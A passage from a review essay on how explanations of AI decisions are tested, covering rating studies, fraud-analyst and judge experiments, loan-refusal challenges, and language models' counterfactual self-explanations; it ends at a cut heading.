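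These relationships are much stronger than those Liedeker and colleagues found, but they are between one opinion and another. The same person gave all eight ratings of each counterfactual, so their overall impression of it could have affected every rating.

High "trust" could also reflect a misunderstanding. According to one counterfactual, a 31-year-old woman must get a bachelor's degree to earn above average. A model's prediction can't establish this, but someone might find it convincing if they mistook a fact about the model for a fact about the world. Domnich and colleagues did not test what participants understood, so their results can't show whether satisfying explanations are useful.

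### From ratings to performance

The heatmap experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* measured opinions and performance in the same 200 people. Depending on the group, the heatmaps covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part of the graph that had determined the AI's answer. The groups correctly predicted 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% of the AI's answers, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

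A large loss of correctness impaired understanding, though the experiment was too small to show whether 85% correctness was worse than 100%. People's ratings of their own understanding fell less steeply. Of those given the least correct heatmaps, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those given fully correct ones.

Across the four groups, no rating had an average correlation with accuracy above 0.24. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly near zero otherwise. Ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were faulty, which is when researchers most need to detect problems. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar pattern, in which ratings of a system's explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy.

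Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether ratings can distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. They taught 189 Americans to choose the best age to start claiming a Social Security pension. A useful explanation might be that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments, while an empty one might be only that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run".

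In a later test without help, people's choices were off by an average of 2.5 years after useful explanations, 3.1 after empty ones and 2.9 after none. Yet people were about equally satisfied with the AI assistant whether its explanations were useful or empty. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a chess experiment in which people also performed better with useful explanations than with empty ones.

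*Beyond Satisfaction* also contains some evidence that ratings predict performance. People who made smaller errors thought the practice had prepared them better (r = −0.39 between error and rating) and rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32). But participants saw their error after each test question, before they gave these ratings, so they may just have been reporting how well the test had gone.

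### Predicting the AI or deciding for oneself

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a simplified test with a more realistic task in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and considered whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question correctly 75% of the time.

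Each person saw two kinds of explanation from the AI. Example-based explanations showed four photographs of meals that the AI had identified as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, from which its answer followed.

In the first experiment, 183 crowd workers saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer (forward simulation). In the second, 102 others gave their own answers. Of these, 18 had no AI help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

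| | Examples | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer (183 people)** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Would prefer this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making their own decision (65 people)** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

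The trust gap reversed. Both gaps are small, but they differ by more than three standard errors in a rough calculation from the published test statistics, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

When the AI was wrong, people did better with examples than with rules (p = .01). When it was right, the difference was not reliable. In signal detection terms, the averages imply a d′ of about 1.1 with examples and 0.8 with rules. So the examples seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them a little more likely to reject advice in general. A photograph can make a mistake easy to see, as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

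This advantage didn't show up in forward simulation, where people predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation. Trust ratings were higher for examples in the simplified test, but higher for rules in the more realistic task. Since examples were better for catching errors, only the simplified test's ratings matched performance. With just two kinds of explanation, that match may be a coincidence. But the result shows that ratings collected during a realistic task aren't necessarily a good guide to performance on it.

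Explanations as a whole helped. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with both recommendations and explanations.

### Does the simplified test force people to pay attention?

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the two tasks demand different amounts of attention. People tend to avoid mental effort. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, whereas someone making their own decision can skip it and simply follow or ignore the AI.

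This could explain the reversal. In the prediction task, people found the rules more demanding than the examples and liked them less. In the decision task, they could avoid the effort by accepting the AI's answer. They may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. This remains a hypothesis because Buçinca and colleagues didn't measure attention.

In a small follow-up, eleven people, mostly graduate students, thought aloud while making their own decisions. Eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely, but the group was small and differed from the crowd workers in other ways. They also tended to accept more of the AI's wrong answers when shown examples, the opposite of what the larger experiment found.

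*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think harder about an AI's suggestions. The 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. These requirements reduced over-reliance on the AI, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

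This supports the idea that people often don't think hard about AI advice unless something makes them. It doesn't show that attention to the explanation helped, because every design with an obstacle also had an explanation. People who decide first or wait may simply think more about the meal.

### Easier to predict, harder to correct

Paying attention to the system can also distract people from the case they are judging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its full formula or only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone.

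In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But they followed those predictions no more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where following them would have improved their estimates. People who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the model when it greatly overvalued two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

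Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overwhelmed people with detail. When they gave some participants in the fourth experiment a note pointing out what was odd about the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing a formula almost disappeared.

This is stronger evidence against relying on forward simulation than the food experiments provide, because the samples were larger (3,800 people in total) and the same people did both tasks. It also complicates the attention account, because everyone had to think about the model to predict its output, yet those who saw how it worked were worse at noticing its mistakes.

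### How far this applies to counterfactuals

The food and apartment experiments did not test counterfactual explanations. The closest parallel is the pair of SafeLimit experiments, where counterfactuals worked better than causal explanations only when people made their own decisions, perhaps largely because counterfactuals made them more willing to drive.

The "actual" food task was also fairly artificial. Crowd workers were paid to judge photographs with a simulated AI, and their answers did not affect what they ate. In the later fraud detection experiments, professionals worked on cases from their own field. A refused loan applicant differs from both groups, and may have enough at stake to study an explanation as closely as the prediction task requires. If so, the attention account would be a weaker reason to dismiss simplified tests for applicants than for officials who review hundreds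 of decisions.

### The case for simplified tests

The most obvious advantage of ratings and simplified tests is cost, since judges and doctors are expensive to recruit. Buçinca and colleagues also acknowledge that insisting on realistic tasks could slow research down.

Simplified tests also give researchers more control. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* set the correctness of a heatmap at exactly 85%, which required knowing the true reason for every answer. This is rarely possible with a real model. The study used abstract graphs so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, as people in the SafeLimit experiments did with what they knew about alcohol.

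*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* also argues that forward simulation sets a minimum standard. If people can't use an explanation to predict what a system will do under ideal conditions, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. On this view, a simplified test can identify explanations that probably don't merit an expensive trial, but it can't show that an explanation works.

The argument is plausible for explanations meant to teach people a system's rule. It is weaker for scrutiny, because people can notice that a particular decision is wrong without being able to predict the next one. For example, a counterfactual can help an applicant spot a wrong income figure without teaching them how the bank weighs debt. A forward-simulation test would not measure this benefit.

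## What happened when explanations were tested on professionals' own tasks?

Few researchers have tested explanations on professionals doing their own kind of work, and those tests have mostly found little benefit. Eight US judges misread counterfactual explanations and then ignored them. Three fraud analysts took longer to decide when they saw feature importance, and their decisions were no better. The main exceptions are in lending, where explanations changed some decisions. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on refused applicants.

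### Eight judges and a risk score

Yacoby and colleagues hoped that a counterfactual might make a judge look again at a defendant's old conviction, and they tested the idea with eight sitting state judges. All eight worked in courts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that rates defendants before trial. It uses nine facts, such as age and earlier failures to appear in court, to calculate one score for the risk of a new arrest and another for the risk of a missed hearing. A locally agreed table turns the scores into a recommendation, which in this experiment ranged from A (the fewest conditions on release) to F (the most restrictive option).

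Each judge thought aloud during a video call that lasted about an hour. They read a case with the tool's recommendation and made a decision, then saw counterfactuals and could revise the decision. Each counterfactual described a single change that would have altered the recommendation. For one defendant rated A, an extra missed hearing would have changed the recommendation to B, and a pending charge would have changed it to C.

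The judges took these changes for facts. One asked whether the defendant now had one missed hearing instead of two. Others wanted to know what the new pending charge was. Lists with changes in both directions confused them, since a record can't have become both better and worse. While they read the lists this way, they changed their decisions to match. In a real court, the same mistake could lead a judge to detain someone over a conviction they never had.

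The researchers then explained that the changes were hypothetical, and the judges stopped considering them. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" No judge who understood a counterfactual changed a decision because of it.

After the first four judges, the researchers added live training on what counterfactuals meant and how a judge might use them. The next four could summarise the explanations correctly, but they still misread them in actual cases and ignored them after being corrected.

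### But-for reasoning

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training caused the trouble. Law students learn to ask whether a victim would have been hurt but for the defendant's actions. To answer, they imagine that the defendant acted differently and everything else stayed the same. The counterfactuals in the experiment changed the defendant's past record, which is fixed by the time of the hearing, and they described how the tool worked rather than what the defendant did.

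This account is plausible, but one of the researchers' own examples complicates it. In employment discrimination cases, courts ask whether a manager would have made the same decision about someone of a different race or gender. That counterfactual also changes a fact about the person to learn about the decision-maker. So judges do know this kind of reasoning, and might use it readily if they were asked whether the tool was biased, but at a pretrial hearing they have to decide what to do with the defendant. The experiment also had no comparison group without legal training, and lay people might have made the same mistake.

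One judge did describe two possible uses for counterfactuals. If a single change moved the recommendation from a monthly phone call to home detention, the judge would wonder about "the underlying math" and ask questions about the tool. The judge might also use the list at a hearing to decide what to ask about, such as the reasons for an old missed court date. This is close to what the researchers had hoped for, but the judge was predicting their own behaviour in imagined cases.

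A study of eight judges can show that counterfactuals don't reliably help, but it can't show that they never help. If three in ten judges would change a decision after seeing one, a random group of eight would include no such judge about 6% of the time. The judges also completed an average of only 4.4 cases each. The charges and risk factors came from real records in an Iowa county, but the researchers invented the names, races and dates, and the judges' decisions didn't affect anyone's liberty.

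The judges may also have had little use for the tool. Several said they cared more about the charge and the defendant's history than about the scores, and one never looked at the recommendations. An explanation is unlikely to affect a decision if the judge disregards the advice it explains. The researchers also didn't know which recommendations were mistaken, so they couldn't say whether the judges were wrong to stick to their decisions.

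### Three fraud analysts

Fraud is easier to study because it usually becomes clear later whether an order was fraudulent. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with an online retailer whose model scored every order for fraud risk. Human analysts reviewed the orders with inconclusive scores. For the study, three professionals who already used the system accepted or declined 1,300 past orders of this kind, half of them fraudulent.

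The analysts first saw only the details of each order, such as the shipping address. In the next stage, they also saw the model's score. In the last stage, they saw the six features that contributed most to the score, coloured red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it. These feature-importance explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter.

The analysts judged 62.0% of orders correctly from the details alone, and 51.0% with the score added, which is about what guessing would give. When they also had explanations, they judged 56.5% to 59.7% correctly, depending on the method. They took 60 seconds per order with the details alone, 45 with the score added, and 43 to 50 with explanations as well.

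So explanations seemed to recover much of the accuracy lost when the score was introduced. However, Jesus and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any explanation and the score alone. The follow-up study mistakenly describes this gain as significant. Even the fall from 62% to 51% was significant only by a lenient standard (p = .08).

### Measuring money instead of mistakes

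That follow-up is Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, which appeared in its final form in 2024. It used the same retailer, model and analysts, with orders the analysts hadn't seen before, but changed several things:

- About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, the true rate among orders under review.
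- The analysts could escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- Each condition had 500 orders instead of 200 or 300.
- Two conditions had sham explanations. One named random features, and the other named irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the card number.
- The main measure of a good decision was money, not accuracy.

The researchers called the measure percent dollar regret. It is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

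$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{good orders blocked}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{frauds approved}} \alpha\, v_i}{\sum_{\text{all good orders}} (1 + \lambda)\, v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of an order. A satisfied customer later spends $\lambda = 3$ times as much again, so a good order is worth four times its value. Blocking one carries a 50% chance of losing the sale ($\beta$) and a 10% chance of losing the customer ($\delta$), which costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. Approving a fraud costs $\alpha = 3$ times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. (The paper prints $\alpha$ as −3, but the formula only works if it counts as a loss of 3.)

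Suppose three analysts each review 100 orders of £100, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × £400 = £34,000.

| Analyst | Frauds approved | Good orders blocked | Accuracy | Loss | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 10 | 82% | £3,200 | 9.4% |
| Lenient | 10 | 4 | 86% | £3,320 | 9.8% |
| Approves everything | 15 | 0 | 85% | £4,500 | 13.2% |

The careful analyst makes the most mistakes but loses the least money. The third analyst reads nothing and is still 85% accurate, more accurate than the real analysts were in any condition.

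### What the second experiment found

Amarasinghe and colleagues report these final figures. The times include ten minutes for each escalated order, and the researchers assumed that escalation always led to the right decision.

| What the analysts saw | PDR | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
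| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

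The score alone made the analysts faster and more accurate, but it did not reliably reduce the money lost. It led them to block fewer good orders, but they caught about as many frauds as before, and blocking a good order costs less than missing a fraud. Fewer escalations accounted for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order.

Adding an explanation to the score brought no reliable improvement in money, accuracy or escalations. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds (p = .01) and TreeInterpreter by about 14 seconds (p = .03). The analysts decided about as well with the sham explanations as with the real ones.

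The table also shows a possible sign of harm, as analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 39% with real explanations. With only about 70 frauds in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap this size, and the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. To check that their conclusion didn't depend on the exact costs they had chosen, the researchers tried many other values and never found a significant difference in PDR.

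The explanations raised analysts' confidence. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although LIME had the highest losses in the table. In 2021, the same three analysts had liked LIME least. They rated the information much lower when the explanations were sham, so they could tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but this didn't help them catch fraud. Ratings predicted performance poorly, as in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments.

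### Why did the two experiments differ?

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different results to their more realistic design. But the two experiments' findings on explanations differ less than the researchers suggest, because neither experiment found that explanations gave a reliable gain over the score alone. The findings differ more on the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost six in the second.

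Measuring money can't explain the conflict, which is about accuracy. The share of fraud doesn't explain it by simple arithmetic either. Recalculated for an even mix of fraudulent and good orders, accuracy in the second experiment is about 65% with details only, 69% with the score, and 64% to 65% with real explanations. The score would still have helped, and explanations would still have added nothing.

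The unrealistic amount of fraud could have affected the analysts' behaviour, though, because people who expect most orders to be legitimate may respond differently to a score when half are fraudulent. The analysts could escalate the hardest cases, but they escalated only 1% to 6% of orders, so this option probably mattered less. They had also gained experience with scores and explanations in the first experiment. That experiment had only 200 orders in the score condition, so its surprising drop may have been due to chance. Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can tell which change mattered.

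In both experiments, the analysts worked under each condition in turn, so practice could have affected any comparison. Of the explanations in the second experiment, SHAP came first and the sham ones came last, when the analysts may have already learned to ignore explanations. The analysts also received no feedback on their mistakes, although they would at work. Only three analysts took part, but they were all the company had for this task.

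Neither experiment tested counterfactuals, which Amarasinghe and colleagues list as future work. The orders were also hard for the model to score, so explanations of its scores could offer little certainty.

### Explanations that changed decisions

Results from medicine are similar to those for fraud. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap that marked the important parts of the scan raised it to 88.5%, which was not a reliable improvement. Lee and Chew's stroke therapists, who saw counterfactuals, became more suspicious of the software whether it was right or wrong.

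Results were more encouraging in lending. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where human evaluators worked with a model. The evaluators did not improve on the model's decisions when given only explanations or only a large amount of information, but when given both, they significantly reduced the default rate and narrowed gender gaps. The researchers think the combination made people rethink a case and notice relevant facts that had been overlooked.

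Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, they argue that an explanation can, by contrast, draw a counsellor's attention to a feature that conflicts with their beliefs and away from other relevant ones. An explanation may therefore widen or narrow what professionals look at, depending on what else they can see.

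Incentives also affect whether people use explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations showed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they avoided the explanations while still asking for the AI's predictions. Loan officers who could recognise an unfair decision may therefore avoid the explanation that would reveal it, while refused applicants have good reason to read it.

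### Four requirements for a sound test

Amarasinghe and colleagues base their design on four requirements from an earlier paper, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*:

1. People do the real task, and researchers measure success by what the task is meant to achieve.
2. The data come from the setting in which people will use the explanation.
3. The participants are the people who do the task in real life.
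4. The comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, with enough cases to detect it and a sound analysis.

In a 2018 study that Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise, five anaesthetists were better at predicting dangerously low blood oxygen with an AI's warnings and explanations than without AI. None of them saw the warnings without the explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

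To meet these requirements with loan applicants, researchers would have to test real refusals on the people refused, using their own data, and measure how often they get a wrong refusal reversed. A lender could randomly send each refused applicant either its usual notice or the same notice with a counterfactual added. Where the law requires reasons for a refusal, the comparison group would have to get the minimum lawful notice instead of no explanation.

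A third group should get a plain reminder to check the income and debts on file, because this might work just as well. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically.

Reviewers who didn't know which letter an applicant had received would then judge every challenge. The first such test should probably cover only errors of fact, since they are the easiest to verify. With random assignment, each group would contain about the same share of wrong refusals, so researchers wouldn't need to find every error to compare how many justified and unjustified challenges each letter produced. Checking a random sample of the unchallenged refusals would show roughly how many errors people missed, and the lender could correct the ones found.

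A test of whether counterfactual explanations lead more wrongly refused applicants to challenge the decision would have to be large. If the explanations raised the share who challenge from 10% to 15%, researchers would need about 680 wrongly refused applicants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If 5% of refusals were wrong, each group would need about 13,600 refusals to include that many.

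Percent dollar regret, the measure used for fraud, counts a wrongly blocked customer only as revenue the retailer might lose. A lender's version would likewise leave out the applicant's losses from a wrong refusal, such as a house purchase that falls through. A test of whether explanations help applicants should count those losses, along with time wasted on hopeless challenges.

### The nearest match

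An online experiment from the UK's financial regulator meets part of this standard. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine that they had applied for credit, and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. They earned money for right answers. Each person judged five applications. The algorithm had correctly accepted one and correctly refused another. It had wrongly refused three:

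- one because its data showed a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have
- one because it looked only at debt-collection accounts and ignored other facts, including an income of £180,000
- one because it failed to consider relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

Participants saw one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the averages for past applicants. Another showed only the features the algorithm had used and how important they were. A third added averages and data sources to those features, and the last also gave the exact decision rule. The table shows approximately how many people judged each refusal correctly.

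| Refusal | All available data | Important features | Features with averages and sources | The same, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Relied on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Ignored relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Telling people more about how the algorithm worked slightly helped some of them spot the false entry, but made them much worse at challenging bad logic. They were no less likely to challenge the correct refusal, so they seem to have become worse at telling correct decisions from wrong ones, not just less willing to object. This is uncertain because there was only one correct refusal and nearly everyone accepted it. Yet 76% to 78% of those given fuller explanations felt confident about challenging a wrong decision, compared with 72% of those who saw the list of data.

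Belton and colleagues suggest that a rule may encourage people to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the rule makes sense. A counterfactual could have the same effect, because it tells people what would have satisfied the rule. However, the experiment didn't test counterfactuals and had no group without an explanation. The applicants were imaginary, and challenging a decision took one click. For the two errors of logic, a decision counted as wrong if it disagreed with the researchers' own prediction of who would miss a payment.

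Field experiments with members of the public are still rare. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) calls such work on automated decision systems "a nascent effort". Two recent studies involved non-experts but did not test whether counterfactual explanations help them scrutinise decisions. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two experiments, from 2022 and 2023, with 18,947 and 30,973 French job seekers, which varied the algorithm that recommended vacancies and the information shown with them. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave customers of a European savings bank investment advice from an AI alone or from an AI and a human together, and measured how far they followed it. Job seekers and bank customers can ignore a poor recommendation, so neither study included a refusal that participants could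 challenge.

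## What changes when a language model decides, explains or judges the explanation?

In most experiments so far, the system based its decision on a short list of facts, and people read an explanation that a computer search or the researchers had produced. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do any of these jobs. A lender could use one to decide on loan applications, a hospital could use one to put another system's counterfactuals into plain words, and researchers already use them in place of people to rate explanations.

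### Two ways to get a counterfactual from a language model

Suppose a language model reads loan applications written as letters and approves or refuses each one. One way to find a counterfactual for a refusal is to edit the letter and submit it as a new application, repeating this until the model approves it. The other is to ask the model what would have changed its decision.

The first method checks every counterfactual against the model's behaviour by having the model decide the edited application. In the second, the model only writes a sentence predicting how it would have decided. This prediction may be wrong, because nobody has run the edited application through the model.

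*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) automated the first method. One language model edits a text, the model to be explained classifies the result, and if the edit fails, the editor gets feedback and tries again. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor, this changed the assigned topic of 90% of news articles, compared with 42% for a simpler method that gave the same editor one try. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it succeeded only 57% to 68% of the time. But the software can detect failed edits, so it doesn't need to show them to anyone.

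This check shows that an edit changes the decision, but not that it is the smallest edit that would. The successful edits to news articles also differed more from the original text than the simpler method's edits did. Wang and colleagues were explaining small text classifiers, but the same loop could be run on a chatbot.

### Do self-stated counterfactuals change the answer?

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven openly available models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question to change the answer, and then answered the rewritten version in a new conversation. On hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, the models gave the intended answer to the rewritten version 33% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On school maths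 problems, the figure was mostly below 10%. In one case, a Llama model had to rewrite a problem so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

Someone who tests a chatbot's counterfactual in the chat that produced it may get false reassurance. Mistral Small reached its intended answer to a maths problem 86% of the time when the earlier exchange was still visible, but never in a new conversation.

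The counterfactual a model gives for its own decision can also change the facts far more than is needed to change the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by asking models to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task used only two to four facts, so they could collect a model's answer to every combination and look up the true closest counterfactual.

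They tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The table shows the results for o3. "Overshoot" is the average distance beyond the closest counterfactual, as a share of the largest distance possible in the data, counting only the counterfactuals that changed the answer.

| Task | Any counterfactual: answer changed | Overshoot | Smallest counterfactual: answer changed | Overshoot |
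|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 16% | 50% | 2% |
| House price | 100% | 42% | 40% | 1% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 50% | 32% | 2% |

Mayne and colleagues asked o3 to revise a house's details so that the model would price it above $1.5 million. In 46% of its answers, o3 gave the largest house the data allowed, with 10,000 square feet and four floors. This is like telling a refused applicant that they would have got the loan with £500,000 more income. When asked for the smallest change instead, the models in the study usually changed too little to alter their own predictions. No model found an exact closest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task.

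Either error could hurt a loan applicant. Someone who is £5,000 short may give up if the stated target is too high, and will be refused again after meeting one that is too low. Inflated counterfactuals are also little use for contesting a decision, because if every fact changes at once, the applicant can't tell which entry was faulty or which rule was improper.

Mayne and colleagues suspect that models' counterfactuals fail because training rarely rewards models for predicting their own answers, so they are bad at it. In 30 reasoning traces from one DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so. Telling that model to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, since o3 always identified the nearest of four options in a separate test. Sensitivity to the question's wording wasn't the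 main cause either. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time.

### Are larger or newer models better?

Larger models seem to be better at editing a text so that their own answer changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edited film reviews and pairs of sentences. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. In the main results of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model of a pair had the higher success rate in 12 of 18 comparisons, although they write that their smaller models did better.

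Kalyvas and colleagues also found that the edits stayed close to the original text. They measured how much of the text survived, not how far the edit was from the smallest one that would have worked, so their finding doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues. Turning "dull" into "engaging" leaves most of a review intact but may go well past the point where the verdict changes. A model can also make that edit by imitating typical positive reviews, without predicting where its own verdict would change.

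A prompt can make a counterfactual look more sensible without making it more accurate. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models first list the words behind their answer, the edits more closely matched the evidence people had marked as relevant, but they didn't change the answer more reliably.

The newest models in these tests, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from April 2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the leading models of 2026. Those models may well do better, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on this task. Without waiting for such a test, a lender could have its software check each self-stated counterfactual by submitting it as a new application before sending it to the applicant. The applicant can't run this check because they have only the letter.

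### Can lay users scrutinise a language model's decisions?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether counterfactual explanations help lay users find errors in a language model's decisions. The closest study is Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* It showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then had them guess GPT-4's answer to an altered question, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Although the altered questions were counterfactual, the explanations gave ordinary reasoning.

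The explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The gain in accuracy amounts to 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which may be due to chance. Hong and Roth nonetheless conclude that explanations help people predict the model. Some explanations led people away from a correct guess by including a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the altered question.

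This was a forward simulation test, so it did not test whether people noticed wrong answers. But a large gain in confidence with almost no gain in accuracy is a bad sign for scrutiny. It also fits the earlier finding that people who saw a language model's reasoning accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong.

### A chatbot that explains heart risk

A language model can also explain a decision it didn't make. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot around a separate model that predicts heart disease risk. A standard program, DiCE, searched for counterfactuals using only factors a patient could change. GPT-4 Turbo then turned them into advice with reasons, answered questions, and offered alternatives if the user found a suggestion impractical.

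The 34 participants had some personal knowledge of heart disease but no technical knowledge of AI. Fourteen were "novices" with little experience of chatbots, and 20 were "informed" users who had used them before. They played the part of a patient and had to find out why the predicted risk was high, how to lower it, and what a particular change would do. Between 82% and 94% succeeded at each task, usually within two or three minutes.

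Informed users scored about 19% higher than novices on these tasks (p = .006). They also felt they understood the advice better, though that difference wasn't reliable (p = .064). Trust was almost the same in both groups.

Informed users asked the chatbot detailed follow-up questions, and one tested it with a question about ballpoint pens. Novices tended to thank it and accept the advice. About 65% of informed users checked the advice against the on-screen charts, compared with 29% of novices. People in an earlier trial had struggled to start a conversation, so the researchers added suggested opening questions. Only four of the 34 participants used them.

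Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the chatbot made counterfactuals more useful, but their main study can't show what the chatbot added because no group saw counterfactuals without it. They also suspect that novices relied on the chatbot too much, but they didn't measure this. To do so, they would have needed to include some wrong predictions or bad advice for participants to catch.

The design may make scrutiny harder. DiCE searches for counterfactuals by running the risk model, but the chatbot then adds reasons that don't come from that model. If it explains that losing weight puts less strain on the heart, this may be medically correct, but it doesn't explain why the risk model gave that score. Users could easily confuse the two, much as people in the salary experiment mistook facts about a model for facts about the world.

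Bhattacharya and colleagues also recommend removing counterfactuals that defy common sense. They imagine a diabetes model whose counterfactual for an overweight young patient is to exercise less. Nobody should give a patient that advice, but it would be strong evidence that the model is faulty. A chatbot that filters out every such counterfactual will make a bad model look sensible. A hospital could instead hide these counterfactuals from patients and report them to whoever maintains the model.

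### Language models as raters

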